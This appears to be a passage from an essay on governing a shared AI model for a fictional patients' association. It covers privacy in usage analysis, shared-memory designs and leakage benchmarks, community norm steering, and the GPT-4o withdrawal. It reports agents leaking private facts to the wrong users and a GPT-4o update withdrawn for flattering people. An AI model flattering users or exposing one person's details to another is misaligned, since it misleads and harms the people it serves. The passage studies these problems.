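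These errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR write their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each. They first tried the questions on public chats, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories.

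The patients' office should therefore always allow "nothing went wrong" as an answer. If a summary suggests that the assistant gives bad advice about missed doses, a pharmacist can test it with invented questions before anyone changes a rule.

### A need that four members share

Suppose four members are trying to conceive, and the assistant gives all of them bad advice about stopping their tablets. Four is far below a minimum of 25 people. In Razeghi's system, if each devotes a quarter of her conversations to the subject, their shares add up to 1, which the noise would easily hide.

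Lowering the minimum to four would reveal the problem but could also expose the four members. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the additional conversations would still come from only four people. If the software counted only conversations, as Mehta's did, their conversations could soon pass a minimum of 25, and the summary would look safer than it was.

Pooling conversations with about a hundred similar associations would bring the number to roughly 400, enough for a summary that doesn't identify anyone. Pooling works for advice about the drug, but not for a problem with one local clinic. To raise a problem like that, the four need an anonymous form or a pharmacist they trust. The office should also remember that a subject missing from the summaries may still matter a great deal to someone.

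Large clusters can cause harm too. If the office publishes that many members ask how to hide a bad week from an employer, employers may become suspicious of everyone in the association. Tamkin and colleagues recognise this risk to groups, which added noise doesn't remove.

### Being counted and having a say

The office can learn from a summary that forty members ask how to make a prescription last, but not what they want the assistant to say. Some may want the least dangerous way to do it, and others may want help paying for the full dose. Their questions could also lead the office to make the assistant refuse to discuss the subject, a rule that most of the forty would have voted against.

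The people whose conversations Anthropic's research partners studied had no part in choosing the questions either. For the study of Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic used only conversations from people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. It lists no such condition for the chats on Claude.ai. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users about this kind of analysis and says that a separate version for safety work can link results to individual accounts. That version also omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, so someone who accepts the research use might reasonably object to the safety use. The association should ask members about the two uses separately.

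Mehta recommends letting people opt out and warns that publishing narrow or stigmatising summaries could discourage people from asking for help. But each person who opts out also makes a shared need harder to detect. If 16 of the 40 opt out, the remaining 24 fall below a minimum of 25, and the office learns nothing about any of them.

Anthropic also interviews volunteers and may combine their answers with aggregate summaries of how they use Claude. The interviews at least let people explain what they want. The association could similarly turn each pattern into an invented case and ask all 300 members to vote in secret on how the assistant should respond.

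## Shared memory alongside private conversations

With shared memory, the assistant can use what it learns from one member to help another the same afternoon, whereas a summary has no effect until the office acts on it. Suppose a patient mentions that the clinic's prescription line now closes at noon on Fridays. The assistant saves a note, and when someone else asks on a Friday morning how to get a refill, it tells them to call before noon.

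### Writing and reading notes

The assistant's weights stay the same throughout. Yang and colleagues express the loop of saving and reading notes in three formulas, slightly simplified here:

new memory = W(old memory, member, request, answer, actions)

visible notes = R(memory, member, request)

answer = f(request, visible notes)

The model f is fixed, so a group steers it through the write step W and the read step R. Both steps take the member as an input, so the software can apply different rules to different members.

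The simplest rules are to share everything or to share nothing, and most systems in which several agents work together follow one of them, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). (An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a database search, to carry out tasks.) Sharing everything leaks private information, while sharing nothing means that every user's agent has to learn the Friday closing time separately.

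### How Claude Tag divides its notes

Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, takes a middle course. It entered public beta in 2026 and replaced an earlier Slack app that had no memory. Slack divides a workspace into public channels, which any regular member can join, and private channels, which need an invitation. Members can also message Claude one to one. Anthropic describes these rules:

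| Where the conversation happens | Notes Claude reads | Notes Claude can write |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel | The channel's and the workspace's | The channel's and the workspace's |
| Private channel | The channel's and the workspace's | The channel's |
| One-to-one message | Those for that conversation | Those for that conversation |

These rules depend on where a conversation happens, not on what it contains, so software can enforce them without interpreting the conversation. A patient who asks about sexual desire in a one-to-one message doesn't have to trust Claude to recognise that the subject is delicate. But nothing from her question is added to the shared notes, so if the answer would help others, she has to raise the subject in a channel herself, which she wanted to avoid.

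In public channels, Claude has to judge whether to save a fact for that channel or for the whole workspace. This distinction seems to have grown sharper during the beta. In July, Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* described memory from public channels as automatically shared across the workspace, but by October every channel had its own notes.

Members can change the notes without a vote, much as they could on a wiki. Anyone in a channel can ask Claude what it remembers there and tell it to correct or forget an entry. Owners, who administer the organisation's Claude account, can also view, edit or delete the memory files of the workspace and its channels. If one patient wrote in a public channel that Claude should always send dosing questions to the clinic, and Claude saved this as a workspace note, it would read that instruction in every channel, and the other 299 members might not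 notice for weeks.

The design gives members reasonable privacy from each other, but when a public channel becomes private, notes already saved from it to the workspace stay readable elsewhere until an Owner deletes them.

The arrangement gives members very little privacy from the operator. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, the transcripts the company stores include senders' names, attached files and the earlier wording of edited messages. During the beta, it keeps all this until someone takes one of a few specific steps, such as disconnecting the workspace. Deleting a reply in Slack doesn't remove it from the transcript. If a member tells Claude to forget a note, Claude stops reading it, but earlier versions of the memory remain in storage. When a patient leaves the association and the office deactivates her Slack account, the notes from her one-to-one messages also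 remain.

This channel protects the third kind of privacy, from people who study the model itself, with almost no extra work. The notes aren't stored in the weights, so nobody can extract them from the model unless someone later trains it on them.

### Permissions that follow each note

Larger organisations often need finer rules than public and private. Rules for them come from Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, a design from Accenture with a private tier for each user and a shared tier. Every note carries a permanent record of who contributed it, when, which agents helped to produce it, and which resources they consulted. When agent a serves user u, it may read a note only if

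- u may currently use every agent that helped produce the note, and
- a may currently access every resource behind it.

Suppose the association runs a second agent, for its telephone volunteers, that can look up members' emergency contacts. Ordinary members can't use that agent, so they can't see its notes. A volunteer who steps down loses access to both the agent and its notes, because the software checks permissions each time it reads them.

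That would suit a hospital, where a nurse and a receptionist have different rights. It does little for 300 patients who all use one assistant with the same permissions, because every note in the shared tier passes both tests. The system then depends on the write step to put each note in the right tier. Rezazadeh and colleagues allow that step to remove names, redact details or block a note from being saved, but the system's builders have to work out when it should do so.

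Other checks have the same limit. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes tests with synthetic users in which separating the stores, or checking who owned each entry, blocked leaks between users. Neither would stop the assistant from revealing a private detail it had already saved as shared. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that avoids part of the problem by never storing conversations. It keeps only things like task settings and finished work, which owners and stewards can edit but viewers can't. That can work for a shared spreadsheet, but most of what the patients know is in their conversations.

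### Sharing the method and keeping the preference

In ShareMem, the system that Hu and colleagues built to share procedures but not preferences, each shared procedure also lists which personal details to look up. For the patients, a shared entry might read "before explaining a missed dose, check which type of tablet this person takes". The system would look up the type in the personal store of the patient who is asking, and the software makes it impossible to search anyone else's store.

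A language model first turns each user's history into local lessons, replacing personal values with instructions to look them up. A second step compares any changes with the shared pool and adds, replaces or removes entries. On a coding benchmark, this left between 1 and 40 shared entries, and a pharmacist could check a pool of that size in an afternoon. A version that only added entries ended up with more than 460 and scored lower.

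Hu and colleagues also tested a version that shared preferences as well as lessons. On a set of delivery, restaurant and travel tasks, one model, Qwen 3.6, succeeded 26.9% of the time with only the user's own history, 25.9% when it also had other people's preferences, and 29.1% with ShareMem. Across all four models, ShareMem was a small improvement over using only the user's own history, averaging 1.8 percentage points.

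The gain from shared memory was larger for people with no relevant history. On the website tasks, Qwen 3.6 gained 4.1 points when users had no experience of the site, 1.3 when about half the tasks were on familiar sites, and nothing when nearly all were. A newly diagnosed patient would probably gain far more than someone who has used the assistant for two years. But shared lessons also spread mistakes. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, some of which failed, ShareMem's score fell by 5.9 points, compared with 1.5 for agents that learned only from their own user's history.

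### Harmless notes that spoil other people's answers

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions like the definition of "last year" that spoiled a later user's patient count. Each made sense for the person who introduced it. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the agent could do correctly without that convention. They then ran each task three times with the earlier user's record in memory and checked whether it changed the result.

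The conventions were of three types:

- **Semantic** conventions change what a term means, as with "last year".
- **Transformation** conventions change how the agent processes data, for example by rounding every cost to a whole number.
- **Procedural** conventions change the steps it follows. One user wanted each patient counted once, and the agent did the same for someone who wanted the total number of events.

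The researchers also tried cleaning the records before saving them. A language model rewrote each one to keep the task and the facts but drop personal preferences and local definitions. If it couldn't separate the two, it saved nothing. The table shows how often the earlier record spoiled a later task, before and after cleaning. MIMIC-III and eICU are databases of hospital records, and the third dataset simulates a Slack workspace.

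| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning worked well on Slack because the memory there contained only messages. In one case, a user had accepted that the #general channel was only for announcements, and the agent later posted another person's survey in the smaller #random. After cleaning removed that remark, the memory contained nothing else to mislead the agent. The hospital records also contained the program code that had produced each answer. Cleaning rewrote the text but left the conventions in the code, and the agent copied them. Procedural conventions were especially persistent because they shaped the whole program rather than a single line.

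The patients' notes would be text, which is encouraging, but a worked plan, like code, can depend on details of the case it was written for. If the assistant saves the timetable that one member used to catch up after missing two doses, that timetable will suit only people who take the tablets twice a day, even if the assistant removes her name and her reasons.

Members would also have trouble noticing the errors, because most of the spoiled runs gave a wrong answer rather than no answer (98% on eICU and 59% on MIMIC-III).

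All these results come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hu and colleagues ran a related check on four newer models, using the version of their system that shared preferences. The software labelled each preference with its owner, identified the current user, and told the agent not to let other people's preferences override hers. The researchers then counted how often the agent had clearly applied someone else's preference, among failed tasks in which it had seen one. On the delivery and travel tasks, it had done so in 1.2% of these failures for Gemma 4 and 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. On coding tasks, the rate was 0.3% for DeepSeek v4-flash but 10.7% for Gemma 4.

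These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because Yang and colleagues chose tasks that a stray note was likely to spoil, and their agent had no labels. Still, the newer results suggest that clear labels and instructions don't fully solve the problem.

### What current models reveal to the wrong person

A misapplied note gives someone a bad answer, but a note can also expose the person it came from. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests for this exposure in 265 invented scenarios in which several people share a system of agents. The agents have to make a decision, such as whether a hospital patient can go home. Each fact is labeled with whether it should affect the decision and who may see it.

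The table gives results for systems in which each person has their own agent, and the agents message each other under instructions to put privacy first. A fact counts as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs.

| Model | Irrelevant or private facts passed on | Restricted facts that reached the wrong person | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 10.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.2% | 13.4% | 59.3% |
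| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 13.1% | 41.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.7% | 15.2% | 57.8% |

For every model and arrangement of agents, at least 79% of runs leaked something or missed a fact the decision needed. Some of the leaks are debatable, since human reviewers agreed with the labels for who may see a fact only 81% of the time. But the models tested are among the strongest available, and every task could be completed without a leak.

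Those runs had no memory. Gupta and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Sol different kinds of memory store, in a system where a coordinator passes messages between the agents.

| Memory | Restricted facts exposed to the wrong person | Needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 58.9% |
| Private stores only | 10.1% | 54.3% |
| Shared store only | 34.8% | 66.4% |
| Private and shared stores | 36.5% | 65.5% |

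Keeping the stores separate cut exposure by more than two thirds compared with sharing one, though the agents found fewer of the facts they needed. Giving the agents both a private store and a shared one didn't help, because they still wrote many sensitive facts to the shared one. Claude Tag's rule for one-to-one messages is stronger than this arrangement because Claude doesn't choose which store to use.

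Leaks also depended heavily on the kind of fact. When a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent held all the information, it passed on only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task. It passed on 43% of facts that looked relevant but weren't, and 36% of private details attached to something useful. For example, a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know that Avi is busy from ten to eleven, but not that he has an oncology appointment. In a test on assigning work, a warning that such details were sensitive reduced leaks only from 18.0% to 16.5%, while giving the agent a version with the detail already removed reduced them to 4.9%.

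This is bad for the patients, because their private details nearly always come with something useful, as in the question about stopping the tablets while trying to conceive.

### Letting one writer see only what it may share

*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower leak rates with MIXUA, a system that takes part of the choice about what to share away from the model that writes the notes. MIXUA splits the record of each task into a protected part and a reusable part. One writer sees the protected part and can save notes only to that user's own stores. A separate writer can save notes for everyone but sees only the reusable part, so it can't reveal a diagnosis that is in the protected part.

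The test used five simulated users and seven agents, which ran on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. By the third round, the agents completed 72.0% of tasks without memory and 85.5% with one store shared by everyone. With MIXUA and a regular review of all the notes, they completed 89.8%. They also followed 89% of the preferences that users had stated only in the first round, compared with 11% when everyone shared one store.

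Wang and colleagues planted private facts where the agents might come across them, and at most 0.02% of their checks found one in notes that other users could read. The test was fairly easy, though, because the agents opened a planted file in only about a quarter of attempts and the facts were in material such as a half-filled loan application next to a programming task. PiSAs suggests that models rarely pass on facts so unrelated to the work. Users' preferences for how to write up a task were more relevant to the work, and 3.6% of checks found one in another user's memory. The split can also fail by putting a patient's pregnancy in the reusable part, where the second writer will see it.

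Members may also want an assistant to forget something they shared. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether assistants with a shared memory can answer legitimate questions, withhold information from people who shouldn't have it, and stop using what someone has asked them to forget. In its medical scenarios, a relative is allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the laboratory results. It tested models including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with several kinds of memory, and no combination did well at all three tasks. Giving the model the entire history often worked best, but required a lot of computation for every question.

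### One person's circumstances or everyone's rule

Suppose a patient tells the assistant, "If I miss a dose, I take it with my next meal." Her doctor told her to do this because she takes slow-release tablets. If the advice became a shared note, it could harm someone who takes the ordinary tablets. Another patient says, "If I need a refill, I send the clinic a text", which works for everybody. The two sentences have the same form, so the assistant can tell which one is safe to share only if it knows something about tablets and clinics that neither patient mentioned.

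Group norms are harder still. When a member says "we call it a flare, not a relapse", she may be reporting what the association agreed last year or what she and two friends prefer. Medical knowledge would not settle this, because it depends on what the other members think. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that access rules do not resolve this question. They specify who may read a note, but a group also has to choose which notes should shape the assistant's behaviour for everyone.

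*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, holds that saving a note to a shared store should never silently widen its intended audience. Under this cautious default, the patient's remark about meals would stay in her own store unless someone deliberately moved it.

A note that moves into shared memory should record whom it applies to. Wang and colleagues require every lesson to describe the situation it fits, and Yang and colleagues suggest tagging notes with the user, the task and the scope. "For members on slow-release tablets, take a missed dose with the next meal" is much safer than the original remark, and if half the association takes those tablets, it identifies nobody. But "for members who stopped the tablets this spring to try for a baby" may describe one woman. In a group of 300, the details that stop others from misapplying a note are often the ones that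 reveal whose it was, so leaving them out protects her privacy but makes it easier for others to misapply the advice.

The assistant could add something to shared memory only after several members had independently said it. This would make it harder for someone to plant a recommendation for her brother's pharmacy, but it would also exclude the four members who are trying to conceive, as a minimum cluster size does.

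A slower procedure would give members more control. The assistant would save everything privately at first. Before passing on anything that might help others, it would show the member the exact wording and ask permission. The pharmacist would see only the wording the member had approved, and would check whether it was true and for whom. Facts about opening hours could go straight into the shared notes, but anything about how the assistant should behave would go to a vote. The office would also have to publish the current notes, since even approved ones change the assistant's answers as they accumulate. The woman trying to conceive might still refuse, and the next member in her position would then have to start without her information.

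## Keeping the model consistent across people and over time

The 300 patients still have to decide whether the same defaults should apply to all of them, whatever the assistant remembers. In the earlier example, 200 preferred a frank answer about doses and 100 preferred a cautious one. The association could give everyone the frank answer, offer both a frank and a cautious version, or let each member adjust the assistant for herself.

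### One default, several defaults or personal settings

With a single default, two people who ask about a missed dose get the same advice. They can compare what they were told, and a pharmacist who finds a mistake can correct it for everyone at once. A single default also helps members who wouldn't know what to ask for. Personal settings take effort, and Kirk and colleagues warn that minorities may have to do most of this work because they may need to change more of the default behaviour.

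But the 100 cautious patients also have a reasonable case, because someone who panics when she reads a list of risks may be better off with the clinic's phone number. A compromise answer might serve neither group. After its public-input study, OpenAI acknowledged that when people disagree, sometimes no single default satisfies everyone, and suggested that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting different values.

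With several defaults, each group could vote on its own version, and the office could test every version before releasing it. But if a member picks her own version, the operator learns her choice, which is far more sensitive if she picks "trying to conceive" than if she picks "frank". If software picks for her based on her messages, it puts her in a category she never agreed to, which Kirk and colleagues list among the risks of personalisation.

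Personal settings accommodate the most disagreement, but they can reinforce what a person already believes. A patient who dislikes being told to see a doctor could gradually end up with an assistant that never mentions one, even when she needs one.

Whether the model should answer everyone the same way probably depends on the subject. The danger of missing a dose depends on the drug and the patient's health, so her preferences shouldn't change the facts she gets, though they can change the length and tone of the answer. Having two defaults for whether the risks or the clinic's phone number comes first would do little harm.

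OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Users can change the defaults but can't override the hard rules. Among the defaults, tone can adapt to a conversation without anyone asking, while truthfulness and objectivity should change only on explicit instruction. If the patients treated referrals like truthfulness, a member could tell the assistant to stop recommending doctors, but it wouldn't stop just because she sounded annoyed.

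### Who sets the limits

Even generous personal settings need limits, and Kirk and colleagues propose setting them in three tiers. The law forbids some things, such as incitement to genocide. Each organisation sets its own limits within the law, and users can adjust the model only within both sets of limits.

The patients would need a fourth tier, because their association sits between the hosting company and the individual member. The association could require every answer about stopping the tablets to mention the danger of stopping suddenly, whatever a member's settings, but it couldn't permit anything the hosting company bans.

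Kirk and colleagues let the organisation decide its own tier without a user vote, and expect profit and strategy to influence its decisions alongside ethics and community norms. OpenAI wants a wide range of views to shape both the defaults and the limits of personalisation, but staff made the final decisions in its study.

Votes on limits should have a higher threshold than votes on defaults, because a member who loses a vote on a default can still change her own settings but can't opt out of a limit. The association might reasonably adopt a default with 55% support and require two-thirds support in each opinion group for a limit.

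### How well a model can adopt a community's norms

Separate defaults are useful only if the model can follow each of them. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *STEER-BENCH* with 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. GPT-4o read comments from both communities on a shared topic, without the communities' names, and wrote multiple-choice questions with the answer each community would give. The researchers then tried to steer 13 models towards each community's answers.

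The best models chose the expected answer about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for people. The 81% appears to be a measure of agreement that already subtracts chance matches. If guessing would match half the time, it corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, so the gap may be larger than it looks. However, the people skipped communities they didn't know, which the models couldn't do. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

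The steering method may matter more to the patients than the scores. Nearly all the models did better with twelve sample answers from the community on the same topic than with no context. The two Claude models did best when the prompt gave only the community's name, perhaps because they had learned about that community in pretraining. The name of a small patients' association is unlikely to be enough for any model, but the office could put sample answers that members have approved straight into the prompt, which generally worked better than fine-tuning on such answers.

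The benchmark assumes that every community has one correct answer to each question. The patients include two groups that disagree about frankness, and a model with a perfect score would give the majority's answer every time.

### Learning norms from accepted posts

Collecting approved answers takes work. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) instead uses posts that a community has already accepted by replying to, sharing or voting for them.

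Like Clio, their software turns texts into embeddings. For a new post, it finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and looks at the replies they received. It then scores a possible reply x by how closely it resembles those replies:

score(x) = log [(1/k) × Σ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)]

Here k is the number of earlier replies, xⱼ is the embedding of the jth reply, and σ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. A reply that resembles many others gets a high score. The software pairs high-scoring replies with low-scoring ones and trains the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, so nobody has to judge the answers.

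In seven Reddit communities, the higher-scoring reply was also the one members had voted for in 57% to 72% of pairs. A reward model trained on people's choices matched members' votes in 65% to 80% of pairs. The collection of earlier replies used in this test included unpopular ones, so the result mainly shows that popular replies tend to be typical.

Gerard and Volkova also applied the method to support communities for people with eating disorders and to Russian-language communities that document conflicts. Language models acting as judges chose replies produced with the method over those of an ordinary fine-tuned model in 54% to 58% of comparisons. The judges assessed whether replies were relevant and sounded authentic, which doesn't establish that they were safe, since encouragement to skip a meal could sound authentic in some eating-disorder forums.

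Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that the method learns a community's bad norms along with its good ones. If the patients' forum has long tolerated bad advice about cutting tablets in half, the assistant would learn to give it. People can also manipulate the method by organising votes, and members who read without posting have no influence. Gerard and Volkova advise against deploying it unless the community consents and there is a way to correct harm, and they recommend explicit human judgement for small or polarised groups.

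### When the assistant and its users adapt to each other

An assistant can also change its community's norms. If members write with it every day, they may start to write like it, and it may then train on what they write. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) describe this process mathematically in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. Their model covers writing style, not opinions, and they tested it only in simulations.

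A style is a list of proportions, such as the share of sentences that contain a hedge like "perhaps". Let p be a member's current style, r the style she would prefer, and q the assistant's style. In each round, her style changes by

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − αᵢ) pᵢ(t) + αᵢ [(1 − λᵢ) rᵢ + λᵢ q(t)]

where α is how fast she adapts and λ is how strongly she conforms to the assistant. The assistant's own style can change in one of three ways:

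| Assistant | Style in the next round |
|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | q(t+1) = q(t) |
| Shared and learning from users | q(t+1) = β q(t) + (1 − β) P(t+1) |
| Personalised | qᵢ(t+1) = β qᵢ(t) + (1 − β) [ρ pᵢ(t+1) + (1 − ρ) P(t+1)] |

P is the weighted average of all members' styles, and β is how much of its old style the assistant keeps. With personalised assistants, each member's own qᵢ replaces q in her equation. The number ρ sets the balance between common and individual feedback, so that every assistant learns from the group's average when ρ is 0 and only from its own user when ρ is 1.

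Suppose patient A prefers to hedge 20% of her sentences and patient B 60%. The assistant starts at 80%, both patients have a λ of 0.5, and both count equally in the average. Their styles eventually settle here:

| Assistant | A hedges | B hedges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Shared and learning | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Personalised, ρ = 0.5 | 27% | 53% | 27 points |
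| Personalised, ρ = 1 | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

When the shared assistant learns from its users, its style moves from 80% to their average of 40%. The group now controls the common norm, but A and B end up just as close together as before. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that this holds whenever everyone has the same λ. Only individual feedback keeps people further apart. In their simulations of 100 people, the average difference between styles, on a standard scale, rose from 0.057 when ρ was 0 to 0.171 when ρ was 1.

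If people conform to different degrees, the shared assistant settles at

q* = Σ wᵢ (1 − λᵢ) rᵢ / Σ wᵢ (1 − λᵢ)

where w is each person's weight in the average. Those who resist the assistant therefore have more influence over it. If A has a λ of 0.8 and B a λ of 0.2, the assistant settles at 52%, much closer to B's preference.

Something similar might happen with preferences about answers, though the model doesn't establish this. If ratings rise over a year, the assistant may have moved closer to what members want, or members may have grown used to it. The office could ask new members to judge the same sample answers, since they have had less time to adapt.

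Thejaswi and colleagues point out that converging on a common style can make text clearer, which would help in dosing instructions. But people may conform more than is good for the group, because each person benefits from sounding familiar and ignores what others lose when everyone sounds alike.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People who have adapted to an assistant can lose something when it changes, even if the change follows a fair vote. A patient might paste in her symptoms every morning and take the resulting table to her clinic. If members vote for shorter answers, the assistant may stop producing the table.

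The reaction to GPT-4o's withdrawal shows how strongly people can feel about such losses, although OpenAI made that decision without a vote. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI also removed several older models from its consumer apps that day. The removal was "a big surprise" to the programmer Simon Willison (2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

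*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. One person wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Arguments about rights appeared in 52% of posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15% of posts with little or no mention of losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such words, and all 1,482 came from 381 accounts, so the sample represents committed protesters better than ordinary users.

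Restoring the model didn't restore the earlier experience for everyone. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It pointed to new controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000.

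In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. In 42% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to restore or keep access to GPT-4o. In 46%, they wanted the company to explain its changes and take responsibility for them, and in 12% they asked for a fairer transition, for example with more notice or a better replacement. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu hadn't finished checking its reliability.

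The protesters' attachment doesn't prove that OpenAI should have kept the model. OpenAI had withdrawn one update to GPT-4o for flattering people, and it presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. Some users may have missed the behaviour the company was trying to correct. A patients' association could face the same conflict if members had grown fond of an assistant that approved of their plans to stop treatment.

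### Versions, notice and a way back

A group that wants to keep or restore an assistant first needs to know which version it has. The name "GPT-4o" covered several versions that behaved differently. According to Wu, the newest fixed copy available to developers dates from November 2024, and OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew. The patients should therefore record the exact model and the edition of their rules.

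Fixed copies also expire. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that the shutdown included fine-tuned versions, so a group would have lost any rules it had trained into them. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that the remaining GPT-4o models will close to developers on January 14, 2027, nearly three months after the article appeared. ChatGPT users had about two weeks' notice.

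A written constitution survives a change of model, but it may work differently on the new one. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that when the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it automatically moved custom assistants to newer models. Business customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April 2026, so an association among them would have had seven extra weeks to test its rules on the replacement.

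Undoing a change to a system prompt is easy, but restoring old weights requires a stored copy and permission to run it. Caswell reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (2026) that companies almost never delete retired models completely, but outsiders can't bring them back. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that one GPT-4o supporter proposed in October 2026 that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models, but not the training data or methods. A group that uses a model with downloadable weights can already keep its own copy, but it has to pay to run the model and misses later improvements.

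The office could also let members stay on the old version for a while. This keeps the assistant stable for each of them, but two members who ask the same question may get different answers. That is acceptable if the versions differ only in tone, but if the new one corrects an error about doses, everyone should get the correction immediately.

The association could vote on ordinary changes twice a year and wait a month after each vote before switching to the new version. The delay would frustrate members who want a quick improvement but give others time to adjust. OpenAI similarly wants to keep revising its Model Spec without letting it become "an unstable moving target".

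### Checking the rules without reading conversations

After each change, the members need to know whether the assistant follows the agreed rules. The office can write a fixed set of requests for each rule, send them from a test account and grade the answers. Rubrics like those in CoVal would give the graders specific criteria. If a language model grades the answers, a pharmacist should check some of its grades.

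The office should test each request many times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If the assistant breaks a rule in 5% of its answers, one test has a 5% chance of catching it, while 59 tests have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Even if 100 tests find nothing, the true rate could be almost 3%. The office should also vary the wording, since members with the same question may write in careful paragraphs or in broken English.

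To compare two versions, the office would give both the same requests and grade them against the same edition of the rules. OpenAI graded older models against newer rules in its Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Spec as possible. This put the older models at a slight disadvantage, though OpenAI believes the rising scores mostly reflect real improvement. Comparisons can also test users' impressions. Many people called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found no published study that had measured such claims, and set out to measure them.

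Members could also donate transcripts. A patient who thinks the assistant broke a rule could select the relevant part of her conversation, remove what she wants to keep private and send it to the pharmacist. She would give up some privacy, but the office wouldn't need access to anyone else's conversations. The pharmacist could write an invented request based on her case, add it to the tests and delete what she sent.

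Donated transcripts can't show how often the assistant breaks its rules. People are more likely to send in conversations that went wrong, and people who ask the most sensitive questions may send nothing. If 4 of 20 donated transcripts contain a violation, the rate across all conversations could be far above or below 20%.

Fixed tests have gaps too. OpenAI notes that many unusual situations appear only when a model is used at scale. A test account may also have no history, while a member's assistant may draw on her settings, a long conversation and notes that someone else left in shared memory. The office could create fictional members with their own settings and notes, but it would have to guess which combinations cause trouble. An office that had tested ChatGPT only with calm, factual requests would have had no sign that emotional ones could go to a different model.

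An operator who knows the test requests can also improve the answers to those requests without improving the rest. The association could publish some tests for members to inspect, and keep others secret from the hosting company until the association runs them.

Rule-based tests also miss qualities that nobody wrote a rule for. A new version could pass every test about doses and referrals and still feel unfamiliar to the people who use it most. Before each switch, the office could ask a few volunteers to use the new version for a week and report what they miss about the old one.
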